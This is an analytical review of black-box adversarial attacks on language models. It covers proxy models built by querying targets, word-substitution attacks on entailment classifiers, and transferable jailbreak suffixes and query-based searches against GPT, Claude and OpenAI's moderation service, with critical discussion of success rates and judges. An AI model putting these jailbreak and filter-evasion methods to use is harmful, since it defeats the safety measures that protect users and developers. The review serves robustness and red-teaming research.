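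Accuracy is a poor guide because it measures agreement on ordinary inputs, not adversarial ones. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering models on SQuAD with identical settings apart from the random start. On a scale where 100 means identical, the models' answers overlapped by 90.4 on ordinary questions but by only 53.0 on nonsense questions assembled from Wikipedia text. So even a proxy trained on the target's complete training set would often disagree with the target on strange inputs. When a copy was trained on the target's answers to such nonsense, its answers overlapped with the target's by 59.2 on new nonsense questions and 86.6 on ordinary ones. The target's answers therefore appear to have been slightly more useful than its training data for matching its behavior on strange inputs.

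The topic of the queries matters most when there are few of them. The copy of the blog classifier had an accuracy of 36.8% when the queries were about 710 Amazon reviews, and 18.0% when they were the same number of news texts. With ten times as many queries, its accuracy was 88.2% with reviews and 83.1% with news texts.

Pretraining matters at least as much. Krishna and colleagues also copied the SQuAD model with QANet, a network without BERT's kind of pretraining. QANet scored 79.5 F1 when it learned from the target's answers to real SQuAD questions, but only 58.9 with the nonsense questions. BERT-large scored 86.1 with the same nonsense. The public model that the attacker downloads therefore supplies much of what the copy knows about language, and the queries mainly teach it the task. (For attacks on chat models, an open-weight chat model can serve as the proxy with no training at all.)

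An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can use several proxies. *SEP-Attack* (2026) builds its attacks on a weighted combination of proxy models and varies the weights so that different attacks suit targets resembling different proxies.

### Proxies built with few queries

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, trained proxies on the target's answers to just 50 texts. Their targets included GPT-4.1 and other chat models used as classifiers. These models are awkward to copy because they may answer with a label that isn't permitted, such as "happy" instead of "joy". The researchers therefore used a public pretrained model to turn each text and its labels into a list of numbers, clustered the 50 lists into a few groups, and trained the proxy to predict a text's group. The attack changes words in a text to push it towards the group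 furthest from it in meaning.

With one query per text, the attack succeeded up to 50.81% of the time, so a few dozen answers may be enough to train a useful proxy when the attacker doesn't care which wrong label the target gives. But when the target is a chat model, the paper counts any change of label as a success, so a change from "joy" to "happy" would count even though the new label isn't wrong. Chat models can also give different answers to the same text each time, which would add successes that the attack did not cause. The paper also reads like a draft, with "XX" in its introduction where one of the main success rates should be.

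If the attacker can keep querying the target while building each attack, the choice of proxy hardly matters. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) describes an attack on a detector of machine-written text that used an average of 63 to 66 queries. The attack succeeded 96.6% of the time with a proxy trained on the same dataset as the detector, 95.7% with a proxy trained on a different dataset, and 96.2% when GPT-2 replaced RoBERTa as the proxy. Presumably the attacker uses the proxy to choose which changes to try, and the target's responses to correct the proxy's mistakes.

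### The target's answers compared with public data

In the clearest comparison, Wallace, Stern and Song trained a translation model with the same design and the same English sentences as their copy of Google's system, but with public human translations into German instead of Google's. Attacks built on this model transferred to Google's system 8.8% of the time, which the researchers describe as about half the rate for the copy.

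They don't say which attack they used. The copy's success rates on Google were 22.0% for reversed words and 17.5% for nonsense, so they more likely used nonsense. If about 176 attacks reached Google in each test, as in the main experiment, roughly 31 attacks from the copy succeeded, compared with 15 from the public-data model. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true ratio could be well above or below two.

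In a simulation using models that the researchers had trained themselves, attacks built on a copy of the target transferred 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% for attacks between two models trained on separate halves of the same dataset. This comparison favours copying, because the copy learned from the same sentences as the target, and an outsider would seldom have those. The researchers call the 11.5% a very rough baseline.

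For classifiers, the evidence is even thinner. He and colleagues show that attacks developed on copies of a classifier transfer to the original, but they did not attack the same targets with a proxy trained on public labels. Their success rates can't be compared with those of Song and colleagues or Na and colleagues, who used other attacks on other tasks and measured success differently. No one seems to have published an experiment that runs the same attack against the same classifier from three proxies: one trained on the classifier's own training data, one on someone else's data, and one on the classifier's answers.

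The benefit of training a proxy on the target's answers probably depends on how private the target's data is. On SNLI, where proxy and target shared a public training set, "nobody" transferred from ESIM to DA almost perfectly, so the target's answers could have added very little. They should help most when no public data resembles the target's, or when the company labels its examples by rules an outsider doesn't know, since the answers may then be the only way to learn what the labels mean.

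Even a doubled transfer rate may not justify the queries needed to train the copy. At 8.8%, an attacker has to send Google an average of 11.4 finished attacks to get one that works, and at 17.5% the average is 5.7. The copy saves 5.7 queries per success but took 4.5 million to train, so an attacker would need about 790,000 successful attacks to make up the difference. This assumes that a failed attack does the attacker no more harm than any other query. An attacker who has only one chance, or who has to get one particular sentence mistranslated, would still be better off with the copy. So would an attacker looking for a universal phrase, if finding one requires the copy, but Wallace, Stern and Song compared the two kinds of proxy only on attacks that change one sentence at a time.

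## Attacks on SNLI classifiers by query alone

An attacker who can query a classifier can attack it without training a copy. The attacker alters a sentence, uses the classifier's answer to judge whether the change is working, and alters the sentence again. One such attack from 2026 cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI to about 2% with an average of 13 queries per input, not counting the queries used to train the attack.

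### Learning from scores

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which later papers often use for comparison. Their attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, weights or training data, but gets a confidence score with each answer. TextFooler deletes one word at a time from the input and sends each shortened version to the target. The importance of a word is

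*p*(correct label | full text) − *p*(correct label | text without the word)

If deleting the word changes the label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's probability.

In an invented example, a model gives entailment a probability of 92% for the premise about a woman slicing bread and the hypothesis "A woman is preparing food". The probability falls to 90% without "woman", 80% without "preparing" and 55% without "food". "Food" therefore has the highest importance, 0.37, and the attacker tries synonyms for it. "Meals" leaves entailment at 88%, but "nourishment" lowers it to 41% and raises neutral to 52%, which changes the label. The attack takes eight queries: one for the original hypothesis, five for the versions with one word removed and two for the synonyms.

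TextFooler checks up to 50 synonyms for each word. It keeps those that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence close to its original meaning, as measured by a separate language model on the attacker's computer. If none of them changes the label, it substitutes the one that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

On SNLI, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% by changing words in the hypothesis, using an average of 60 queries. The hypotheses average eight words, so ranking the words by importance took only a few queries, and roughly 50 went to testing synonyms. The ranking made the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still got 59.2% right.

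*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reduced the number of queries needed for the second step. It used a separate copy of BERT to suggest words that fit the context, and stopped at the first one that changed the label. This took 16 queries on average and reduced accuracy to 7.4%. Attacking the longer premise took 30 queries and reduced accuracy to 16.1%. A genetic algorithm from 2018 had needed 613 queries on the same task, so most of the reduction on SNLI came within two years. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, report using 75% fewer queries on average than earlier attacks across several classification and entailment tasks.

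Some of these attacks count as successes only because the edit changed the correct label. Jin and colleagues had people label 100 SNLI hypotheses before and after the attack, and the two labels agreed 85% of the time, compared with 92% for film reviews. In their example, the premise is about a kid running, and changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" in the hypothesis makes neutral the right answer.

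### Learning from labels

With label-only access, the attacker can't rank the words this way. In the example, the model labels the full hypothesis and all five shortened versions "entailment", so the attacker can't tell that "food" matters more than "woman".

Label-only attacks therefore usually begin with large changes. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), like earlier work, first replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes. It then puts the original words back one at a time, as long as the label stays wrong, and looks for closer synonyms for the rest. For an eight-word hypothesis, one round of putting words back takes at most 36 queries.

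The four label-only methods compared here all use the same random start, so they all leave BERT with 1.3% accuracy on SNLI. Each method uses most of its 1,000-query budget to bring the text closer to the original, rather than to change the label. On a similarity scale that goes up to 1, HQA-Attack reached 0.54 and the earlier LeapAttack reached 0.35.

A label-only attacker can also use past successes to estimate which words matter. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts how often changing the word at each position has produced a wrong label, and uses these counts in place of scores. Even so, in a test on film reviews, only 29% of the altered texts that LBA selected during its search got a wrong label.

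Label-only attacks can nevertheless need fewer queries than attacks that use scores. Guo and colleagues gave each attack 50 queries per film review, including the queries for the random start. The label-only attacks changed BERT's answer for 91% of the reviews, while TextFooler changed it for 14%. The reviews average 20 words, so TextFooler uses a large share of its queries to rank them, whereas a random start changes many words at once. With 150 queries the figures were 95% and 73%, and LBA also changed a smaller share of the words than TextFooler did (12% against 15%). TextFooler dates from 2019, and Guo and colleagues did not test BERT-ATTACK, so this comparison probably understates the value of scores.

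The attacks preserved meaning less well when they used fewer queries. When attacks were limited to 100 queries per review, volunteers gave LBA's altered texts their original label only 70% of the time, and the other label-only attacks scored lower. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues with a limit of 1,000 queries, HQA-Attack scored 87%. LBA has no results on SNLI, where a single substitution affects a larger part of the text than in a review.

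Liu and colleagues also attacked sentiment services from Google and Alibaba, with a limit of 350 queries. HQA-Attack changed about 7% of the words on Google and 6% on Alibaba, but the paper doesn't report the share of attacks that succeeded. They justify the label-only setting by saying that most real APIs do not reveal confidence scores. However, Google's service does return a sentiment score, which an attacker could use along with the label.

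### A trained attacker

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, use the target's scores to train an attacker before the attack begins. The attacker is itself a BERT model that suggests replacement tokens, and training adjusts only 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. During training, it replaces tokens at random positions and sends the result to the target. The reward is

*p*(correct label | original text) − *p*(correct label | altered text)

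and training makes a replacement more likely in proportion to its reward. In one example from the paper, replacing the full stop after "people" with a "g" changed BERT's answer from entailment, at 92%, to neutral, at 58%. Entailment could then have had at most 42%, so the reward was at least 0.50. A replacement that lowered the confidence by one point would earn 0.01 and have little effect on training. This is reinforcement learning, and it works without the target's gradients because the reward depends only on its outputs.

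The attack itself resembles TextFooler. It ranks the tokens by how far the confidence falls without each one, takes the top three, and tries up to 40 replacements for each until the label changes. Chen and colleagues report these results for SNLI, all against BERT:

| Attack | Feedback | Post-attack accuracy | Queries per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | Scores | 2.03% | 13 |
| The same attacker, untrained | Scores | 5.73% | 18 |
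| TextFooler | Scores | 4.00% | 60 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Scores | 5.73% | 16 |
| HQA-Attack, SSPAttack, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack | Labels | 1.30% | Budget of 1,000 |

Post-attack accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model still labels correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the label-only methods directly with the others, because the label-only methods get less feedback and are allowed many more queries. The difference in accuracy may also be due to chance, since RL-ATTACK's 2.03% has a standard error of 0.54 points.

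The BERT-ATTACK figure looks like a copying error. Li and colleagues reported 7.4%, and 5.73% is the figure for the untrained attacker two rows above.

RL-ATTACK probably changes about as many words as TextFooler, although its reported rate is much lower, at 5.1% of tokens compared with 18.5%. An attack has to alter at least one word, and 5.1% of an eight-word hypothesis is less than half a word, so Chen and colleagues probably divided by the combined length of the premise and hypothesis, which is about 26 words. On that basis RL-ATTACK changes about 1.3 words, while TextFooler, measured on the hypothesis alone, changes about 1.5.

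RL-ATTACK can use any token, whereas TextFooler has to choose synonyms. The reward can include a term for preserving meaning, but Chen and colleagues gave it no weight on SNLI. They also didn't have people check the labels. Replacing a full stop with a "g" leaves the right answer unchanged, but replacing "a" with "no" may change it, so the true error rate could be well below what the 2.03% implies.

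### Queries that the count leaves out

The 13 queries cover only the attack on each input. Chen and colleagues first trained the attacker on SNLI's training set, using confidences from the BERT classifier it would later attack. They say that "training queries are not a heavy concern" because the target runs offline and takes few resources to query. That is true for researchers testing their own classifier, but an attacker who has the classifier offline can usually read its weights too and doesn't need a black-box attack. An attacker with only API access would have to send all the training queries to the provider.

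The paper doesn't say how many queries the attack used on SNLI. Computing the reward requires scoring both the original text and the altered text, so a single pass through all 550,152 training pairs would take about 1.1 million queries. In their chat model experiments, Chen and colleagues trained on 16,776 prompts, and a run of that size on SNLI would take about 33,600 queries. Trying different training settings, as they did, would multiply either figure.

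The trained attacker uses five fewer queries per input than the untrained one, so it would have to attack about 6,700 inputs to make up for 33,600 training queries, or 220,000 inputs to make up for 1.1 million. TextFooler uses 47 more queries per input than the trained attacker, so compared with TextFooler, the numbers are about 700 and 23,000. With about as many queries as training takes, an attacker could instead copy the target and read the copy's weights, since Krishna and colleagues copied a MultiNLI classifier with 392,702 queries.

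The label "black-box" therefore covers an attacker who may have used half a million labelled pairs from the target's training set and a very large number of its scores. The result for the untrained attacker is more informative for an outsider, because that attacker needs a downloaded BERT, the target's scores and the correct label of each input. It reduced accuracy to 5.73%, and training lowered that by another 3.7 points, which is a small gain for so much extra access.

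### One input at a time or one trigger for all

Even excluding the training queries, attacking each input separately takes more queries as the number of inputs grows, while a universal trigger needs none at the time of use. Changing 10,000 inputs at 13 queries each takes 130,000 queries. TextFooler would need 600,000, and a label-only attack that used its full budget would need 10 million.

Thirteen queries for a single input would fit within most of the limits that respondents gave in the survey by Grosse and colleagues, except where they allowed no queries. The total number of queries is harder to hide, as *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that high query counts make attacks easy for monitoring systems to catch. Queries that differ by only a word or two could make the pattern more obvious. *SEP-Attack* also describes the number of queries as a practical obstacle to such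 attacks.

Attacks on single inputs are much more effective on contradictions than one-word triggers are. The strongest triggers left the DA classifier with 26.5% accuracy averaged over the three classes, and most of its correct predictions were on contradiction pairs. RL-ATTACK left BERT with 2.03% accuracy over all three classes, so it must have flipped most of the contradictions as well. The models differ, but the type of attack could plausibly explain the gap. Wallace and colleagues only add a word to the hypothesis, while an attack that replaces words can remove the one that signals contradiction.

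The finished texts also transfer less well than the best triggers. When Jin and colleagues tested two other classifiers on SNLI examples that had fooled BERT, ESIM labelled 54.6% of them correctly and InferSent 58.2%. The trigger "nobody", by contrast, worked almost perfectly on models that were not used to find it. An attacker who switches to a new target would therefore have to repeat much of the work.

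### Random words in place of gradients

An attacker with query access can also search for a universal trigger by trying words on a set of examples and keeping the best one. Arockiaraj and colleagues included this as a simple baseline in their small replication. They put random words from the vocabulary, one at a time, in front of the hypotheses and chose among them by the model's loss. The table compares the chosen word with the one from the gradient search for each pair of true and target labels.

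| True label and target | No trigger | Random sample | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment to contradiction | 90.96% | 0.60% ("sisters") | 0.12% ("mars") |
| Entailment to neutral | 90.96% | 0.18% ("zombie") | under 0.1% ("joyously") |
| Neutral to contradiction | 88.07% | 3.52% ("no") | 2.63% ("cats") |
| Neutral to entailment | 88.07% | 10.36% ("rats") | 1.42% ("mars") |
| Contradiction to neutral | 79.53% | 66.08% ("festival") | 59.55% ("joyously") |
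| Contradiction to entailment | 79.53% | 66.72% ("talents") | 66.08% ("amusing") |

The random sample fell furthest behind in moving neutral pairs to entailment, but even there it removed most of the model's accuracy. The figures show only how often the model still gave the correct label, not which wrong label it gave. "Mars" is listed as the word for moving entailment pairs to contradiction and also for moving neutral pairs to entailment. It is unlikely to do both, so many of those neutral pairs were probably labeled contradictions.

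Random sampling also worked with three-word triggers on film reviews, though less evenly. It cut accuracy to 11.3% on positive reviews and 20.3% on negative ones, while the gradient search cut it to 8.6% and 9.3%, respectively.

Gradients are therefore helpful but not necessary on SNLI, at least for entailment pairs, because so many words work as triggers that an attacker can find one by trial and error. The number of tries needed is unclear because the paper doesn't give the number of words sampled. If one word in 100 is a strong trigger, a sample of 300 words would include at least one about 95% of the time, and testing each word on 100 pairs would take 30,000 queries. RL-ATTACK would use that many on about 2,300 inputs, so random search would take fewer queries for anyone with more inputs than that. An attacker could reduce the search to 4,000 queries by testing every word on ten pairs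 and then only the ten best on 100.

The random search still needed labelled pairs, which Arockiaraj and colleagues took from SNLI's development set, and the model's probabilities, which are required to compute the loss. The model's predicted labels alone might be enough to find the strongest triggers, because an attacker could count how many of the 100 predictions each word changes and would be unlikely to miss a word that changes nearly all of them. Triggers are much weaker for contradiction pairs, so the attacker would need scores or many more pairs to find them.

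## Chat models reached only through an API

An attacker who targets a chat model usually wants it to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers call an attack that achieves this a jailbreak. The attacker has only API access to a closed model such as GPT-4 or Claude, but can use an open-weight chat model as the proxy.

In 2023, triggers built this way appeared to work on several commercial systems. In later tests, they often failed on other models, and success rates depended heavily on how researchers decided whether an answer was harmful.

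### The 2023 transfer results

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted the gradient search that Wallace and colleagues had used on classifiers. Their trigger is a 20-token suffix added to the user's request. The search selects for suffixes that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

The attack needed 25 harmful requests and the weights of a few open models. Two searches, with different random starts, used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA. A third search added two sizes of Guanaco, another LLaMA-based model. Each search ran for 500 steps and tried 512 candidate suffixes per step, or 256,000 in all. A search on two models took fewer than the 12.8 million model runs needed to check every candidate on all 25 requests, because it started with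 one request and added the others gradually. All of this runs on the attacker's own hardware.

They then tried the suffixes on 388 other harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that each commercial model attempted to fulfil.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
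| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix in the last row is the other three joined together. Alone, it reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, which often failed to understand the longer input. The paper's text gives slightly different figures in places, including 53.6% for GPT-4.

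The highest figures therefore describe an attacker who can try several suffixes, using at most four queries per request, and recognise a success. PaLM 2 is a special case because its answers were random, and Zou and colleagues sampled eight for each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. If each answer had a 5% chance of being harmful, at least one of the eight would be harmful about 34% of the time. The 31.7% for PaLM 2 may reflect a much lower rate per answer, and it isn't comparable with the 34.3% for GPT-3.5.

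An attacker who never queries the target also can't tell when to stop searching. In the search on all four open models, transfer improved during the first half and then declined, even though the suffix kept improving slightly on those models.

One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and almost all of them then succeeded. This fits the objection from industry that real attackers guess, although the reworded requests still used a suffix that had taken a great deal of computation to find.

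These figures are for systems from 2023. Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and expected their published examples to stop working.

### Vicuna as a partial copy of ChatGPT

Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes worked best on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's answers. That makes Vicuna a partial copy of the target, and research on images had already found that attacks transfer well from a copy to its original. They propose testing the idea by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4.

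Their own results only partly support the explanation. Suffixes built on Vicuna alone worked as well on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5. After subtracting the requests that succeeded without a suffix, the gain was slightly smaller on GPT-4 (26.5 points compared with 32.5). The explanation also doesn't account for Claude 1, where the success rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% when they added Guanaco to the search.

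In another experiment, suffixes built on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers did better on average across a group of black-box models than suffixes from other sources. This average doesn't show whether such suffixes work especially well against Claude itself.

Zou and colleagues mention a second possible reason for Claude's resistance. Claude's chat website seemed to filter requests before the model saw them, but the API did not. They report setting Claude's temperature (how random its answers are), which suggests they used the API for the main test. If so, the filter can't explain the 2.1% on Claude 2.

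### A test on 13 open models

On a closed system, researchers can't separate the model's resistance from the effect of filters around it. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, therefore tested transfer mainly between 13 open models. They used three sets of source models from the 2023 work: the smaller Vicuna, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. For each set, they built three triggers using 25 instructions, with up to 24 hours of computing per trigger.

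A trigger's gain was the share of harmful answers with the trigger minus the share without it, and negative gains counted as zero. Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, labeled each answer as harmful or not.

The mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and Starling-7B-β. All three had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. None of them gave a harmful answer to the test instructions without a trigger, so a gain of zero means that all 225 attempts on each model failed (nine triggers on each of 25 instructions).

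The test was also easier than the one in 2023, because Meade and colleagues tried the triggers on the same 25 instructions they had used to build them. Some triggers did transfer to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, which had no preference training. But the triggers transferred poorly to OpenChat-3.5, which also had none, so the type of training doesn't explain every case.

Triggers also failed to transfer between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The failure from the larger to the smaller model is weak evidence about transfer, because the triggers hardly worked on the larger model itself, raising its rate of harmful answers by an average of 4 percentage points, or three successes in 75 attempts. The failure from the smaller to the larger model is more informative if the triggers worked on the smaller one. In a separate replication of the 2023 set-up, three triggers built on the smaller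 model succeeded 50% of the time on average.

The best of those three triggers reached 84.6%, close to the 88% that Zou and colleagues reported. On new instructions, the best reached 59.7% and the average was 38%. An attacker who can test triggers on the target can keep the best one. Without testing, an attacker should expect the average.

Meade and colleagues also made a copy much like the one Zou and colleagues had proposed, but of Llama 2 instead of Claude. They trained the version of Llama 2 without chat training on answers from the chat version. The copy learned to refuse, and gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of instructions, averaged over five benchmarks. But triggers worked on it quickly, which they did not do on the original. In a further experiment, the copy was one of 21 sources of triggers, and triggers from even the best source other than the original almost never transferred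 to the original.

A copy of the target is therefore not necessarily a good proxy. The search may have found weaknesses the original doesn't share because the copy learned which requests to refuse but not what makes the original resist strange inputs. Similarly, copies of classifiers agree with their originals far more on ordinary inputs than on nonsense.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer of triggers to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They give these results little weight because OpenAI may have patched the models and outsiders don't know what filters or hidden instructions surround them. The weak result on GPT-4 could mean that the original transfer was fragile or that OpenAI had patched the model. The continued success on GPT-3.5 suggests that OpenAI had not put an effective filter in front of all its models.

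Later reports also disagree. Niloy and Rahaman cite a 2025 study, also led by Niloy, that reported a 65.1% success rate on "ChatGPT-4" with attacks transferred from Vicuna. The 2024 paper *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* claims that suffixes found by this kind of search are inherently universal and transferable, even when the search used only one model and one request.

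That claim conflicts less with Meade and colleagues than it seems to. They don't deny that transferable triggers exist, but they say that most runs of the search fail to find one, and they ask researchers to report how many runs an attack took. If a few suffixes transfer widely and most do not, a paper that reports its best suffix and a paper that reports an average can both be right.

### What predicts transfer

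Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that distinguish the suffixes that transfer. They built 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests and 100 different random starts per request.

Their main measure uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. They average the activations over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. The result, *v*, is called the refusal direction, because earlier research had found that adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. The push of a suffix is

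*a* · *v* − *a′* · *v*

where *a* is the activation for the request alone and *a′* is the activation for the request with the suffix. In an invented example with two numbers, *v* is (1, 0), *a* is (4, 1) and *a′* is (1, 3). The push is 4 − 1 = 3, so the suffix has moved the model away from refusal. It has also moved the activation sideways by 2, from 1 to 3 in the second number.

Suffixes that pushed a model's activations strongly away from the refusal direction were the most likely to transfer. Shifts perpendicular to that direction mattered less, and their effect varied between models. Requests that only weakly activated the refusal direction before a suffix was added were easier to attack.

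Similarity between requests did little to predict whether a suffix built for one would work on another. Ball and colleagues tried each suffix on the 99 requests it was not built for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. A statistical model that also allowed for differences between individual requests and suffixes explained between 61% and 79%. Some suffixes failed on their own request but worked on others. An attacker therefore gains little by collecting requests similar to the target request, and more by building many suffixes and finding a strong one.

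An attacker with only API access can't measure how far a suffix pushes a closed model's activations away from refusal, because the API doesn't return activations. The attacker could measure this on a proxy model, but a suffix that pushes the proxy away from refusal may not do the same to the target.

Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than the other way round. They describe Llama 3.2 as the more aligned of the two, so a resistant model might make a better proxy. However, Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes, so Llama's suffixes may have transferred better only because Qwen is a weak target. Meade and colleagues built triggers on six preference-trained models and found that they did not transfer consistently.

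### Searching with the target's own probabilities

An attacker without a good proxy can use the target's answers during the search. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2% success rate on Claude as an example of what happens with a poor proxy. The paper also pursues a harder goal, making the model produce an exact harmful string chosen in advance. Ordinary transfer failed completely at this in four tests between open models, including tests between two sizes of Vicuna.

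The attack uses a proxy model on the attacker's computer to narrow down the candidates, then uses the target's own probabilities to choose which one to keep. With the larger Vicuna as proxy and the smaller one as target, the success rate rose from zero to 38.8%. It reached 79.1% when the smaller Vicuna served as its own proxy, so a good proxy still helped.

The attack needs score access because it uses the probability that the target model assigns to each token of the chosen string. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI restricted the API features that Hayase and colleagues used to calculate these probabilities, which made the attack more expensive.

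Their commercial target was a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that continues a text, not the chat version. They allowed up to $1 of API use for each of 574 strings and spent $80, or about 14 cents per string. The attack succeeded on 79.6% of the strings with a limit of 10 cents each, and on 86.0% with a limit of 20 cents. The starting prompt alone was enough for 161 strings, or 28%. The search succeeded on about 72% of the remaining strings with the 10-cent limit and about 81% with the 20-cent limit.

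Hayase and colleagues give more detail about costs than about query counts. They say that their runs on open models, which tested up to 256,000 candidates, used nearly 400 times as many queries as they allowed on closed models. That implies a limit of roughly 650 candidates per string. Calculating one candidate's probabilities could take several API calls, so the provider would have received more than 650 requests for the hardest strings. The attack succeeded on 97.9% of strings of up to 20 tokens and much less often on longer ones.

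The proxy in this experiment was a version of Mistral 7B with no safety training. Hayase and colleagues consider such a model unsuitable as a source for pure transfer because it has no refusals to overcome, but it was good enough to narrow down the candidates. Query access therefore made the choice of proxy less important, as it had in an attack on a detector of machine-written text. The researchers also developed a version of the attack that needs no proxy but moderately more queries, and used it to get text past OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier that flags harmful content, with a success rate of nearly 100%.

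The query-based attack and the 2023 suffixes suit different attackers. A finished suffix takes only a handful of queries and requires only the model's text output, but it may not work on the target model. The query-based attack is more dependable where scores are available, but the attacker has to send the provider hundreds of odd prompts for each string. The query-based attack has to produce an exact string, while a suffix only has to make the model cooperate, so their success rates can't be compared.

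### Results on GPT-5.4-mini

More recently, Chen and colleagues also tested their attacker, RL-ATTACK, on chat models, including a closed one. To save money, they trained it on Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier with 12 billion parameters, and sent no training queries to the chat models.

This is another form of transfer from an open-weight proxy, but the proxy's task is quite different from the target's. The attacker learned to change how the Llama Guard classifier labels a prompt, and a chat model won't necessarily answer a prompt that a classifier labels safe.

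During the attack, a judge labels the chat model's answer to each altered request safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues used two judges, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service. They compared RL-ATTACK with the same attacker before training and with PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The table gives the share of answers that each judge still considered safe.

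| Target | Judge | RL-ATTACK | Untrained attacker | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Llama Guard | 11.5% | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI moderation | 42.0% | 61.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Llama Guard | 92.6% | 97.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI moderation | 84.0% | 84.4% | 97.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini resisted all three attacks far better than GPT-3.5 did with either judge. Against GPT-5.4-mini, RL-ATTACK averaged 29.0 queries per request with Llama Guard as the judge and 26.2 with the moderation service. PAIR used about twice as many.

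It is unclear how much RL-ATTACK achieved on GPT-5.4-mini, because the comparison doesn't include the original requests without an attack. Llama Guard classified 7.4% of the answers as unsafe. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of harmful requests that had no suffix. If GPT-5.4-mini had a similar starting rate under Llama Guard, the attack would have added nothing. Training also made almost no difference under the moderation service, where the gap was 0.4 points with a standard error of 3.7.

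These results say little about the strongest closed models. Chen and colleagues left those out because they expected providers to ban their accounts.

### How the judge changes the result

On GPT-5.4-mini, whether PAIR or RL-ATTACK ranks higher depends on which judge classifies the answers. With Llama Guard as the judge, PAIR produced unsafe answers to 22.4% of requests and RL-ATTACK to 7.4%. With the moderation service, the figures were 3.0% for PAIR and 16.0% for RL-ATTACK.

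The judges may use different criteria. Hayase and colleagues say OpenAI's service detects, for example, hateful or explicit sentences, so it could pass a calmly worded answer that helps with a crime. This might explain why the service flagged fewer of PAIR's answers, but not why it flagged more of RL-ATTACK's.

The judge also affects the attack while it runs. RL-ATTACK keeps querying the model until the judge flags an answer as unsafe, so each query adds another chance of a false flag. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 200. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one of 29 safe answers about 14% of the time. Errors on nearly identical prompts probably aren't independent, which would lower this figure. Even so, a judge that is accurate on single answers can produce a noticeable apparent success rate for an attack that never works.

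False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If *r* is the true success rate, *c* is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and *f* is the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = *c* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

With *c* at 90% and *f* at 3%, a true rate of 80% gives a measured rate of 72.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. A true rate of 2% gives 4.7%, more than double the real figure. The 2.1% on Claude 2 and the 7.4% on GPT-5.4-mini are therefore much more sensitive to the judge's errors than the 86.6% on GPT-3.5.

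Niloy and Rahaman show how misleading a poor judge can be. They sent 250 hand-written prompts, without optimised triggers, to each of seven open-weight models and scored the answers with two judges. One counted an answer as a success unless it was very short or contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals. The other, the language model Phi-4, assessed the answer's content.

| Model | Refusal phrases | Content, any harm | Content, clearly harmful |
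|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| All seven models | 27.0% | 29.1% | 2.6% |

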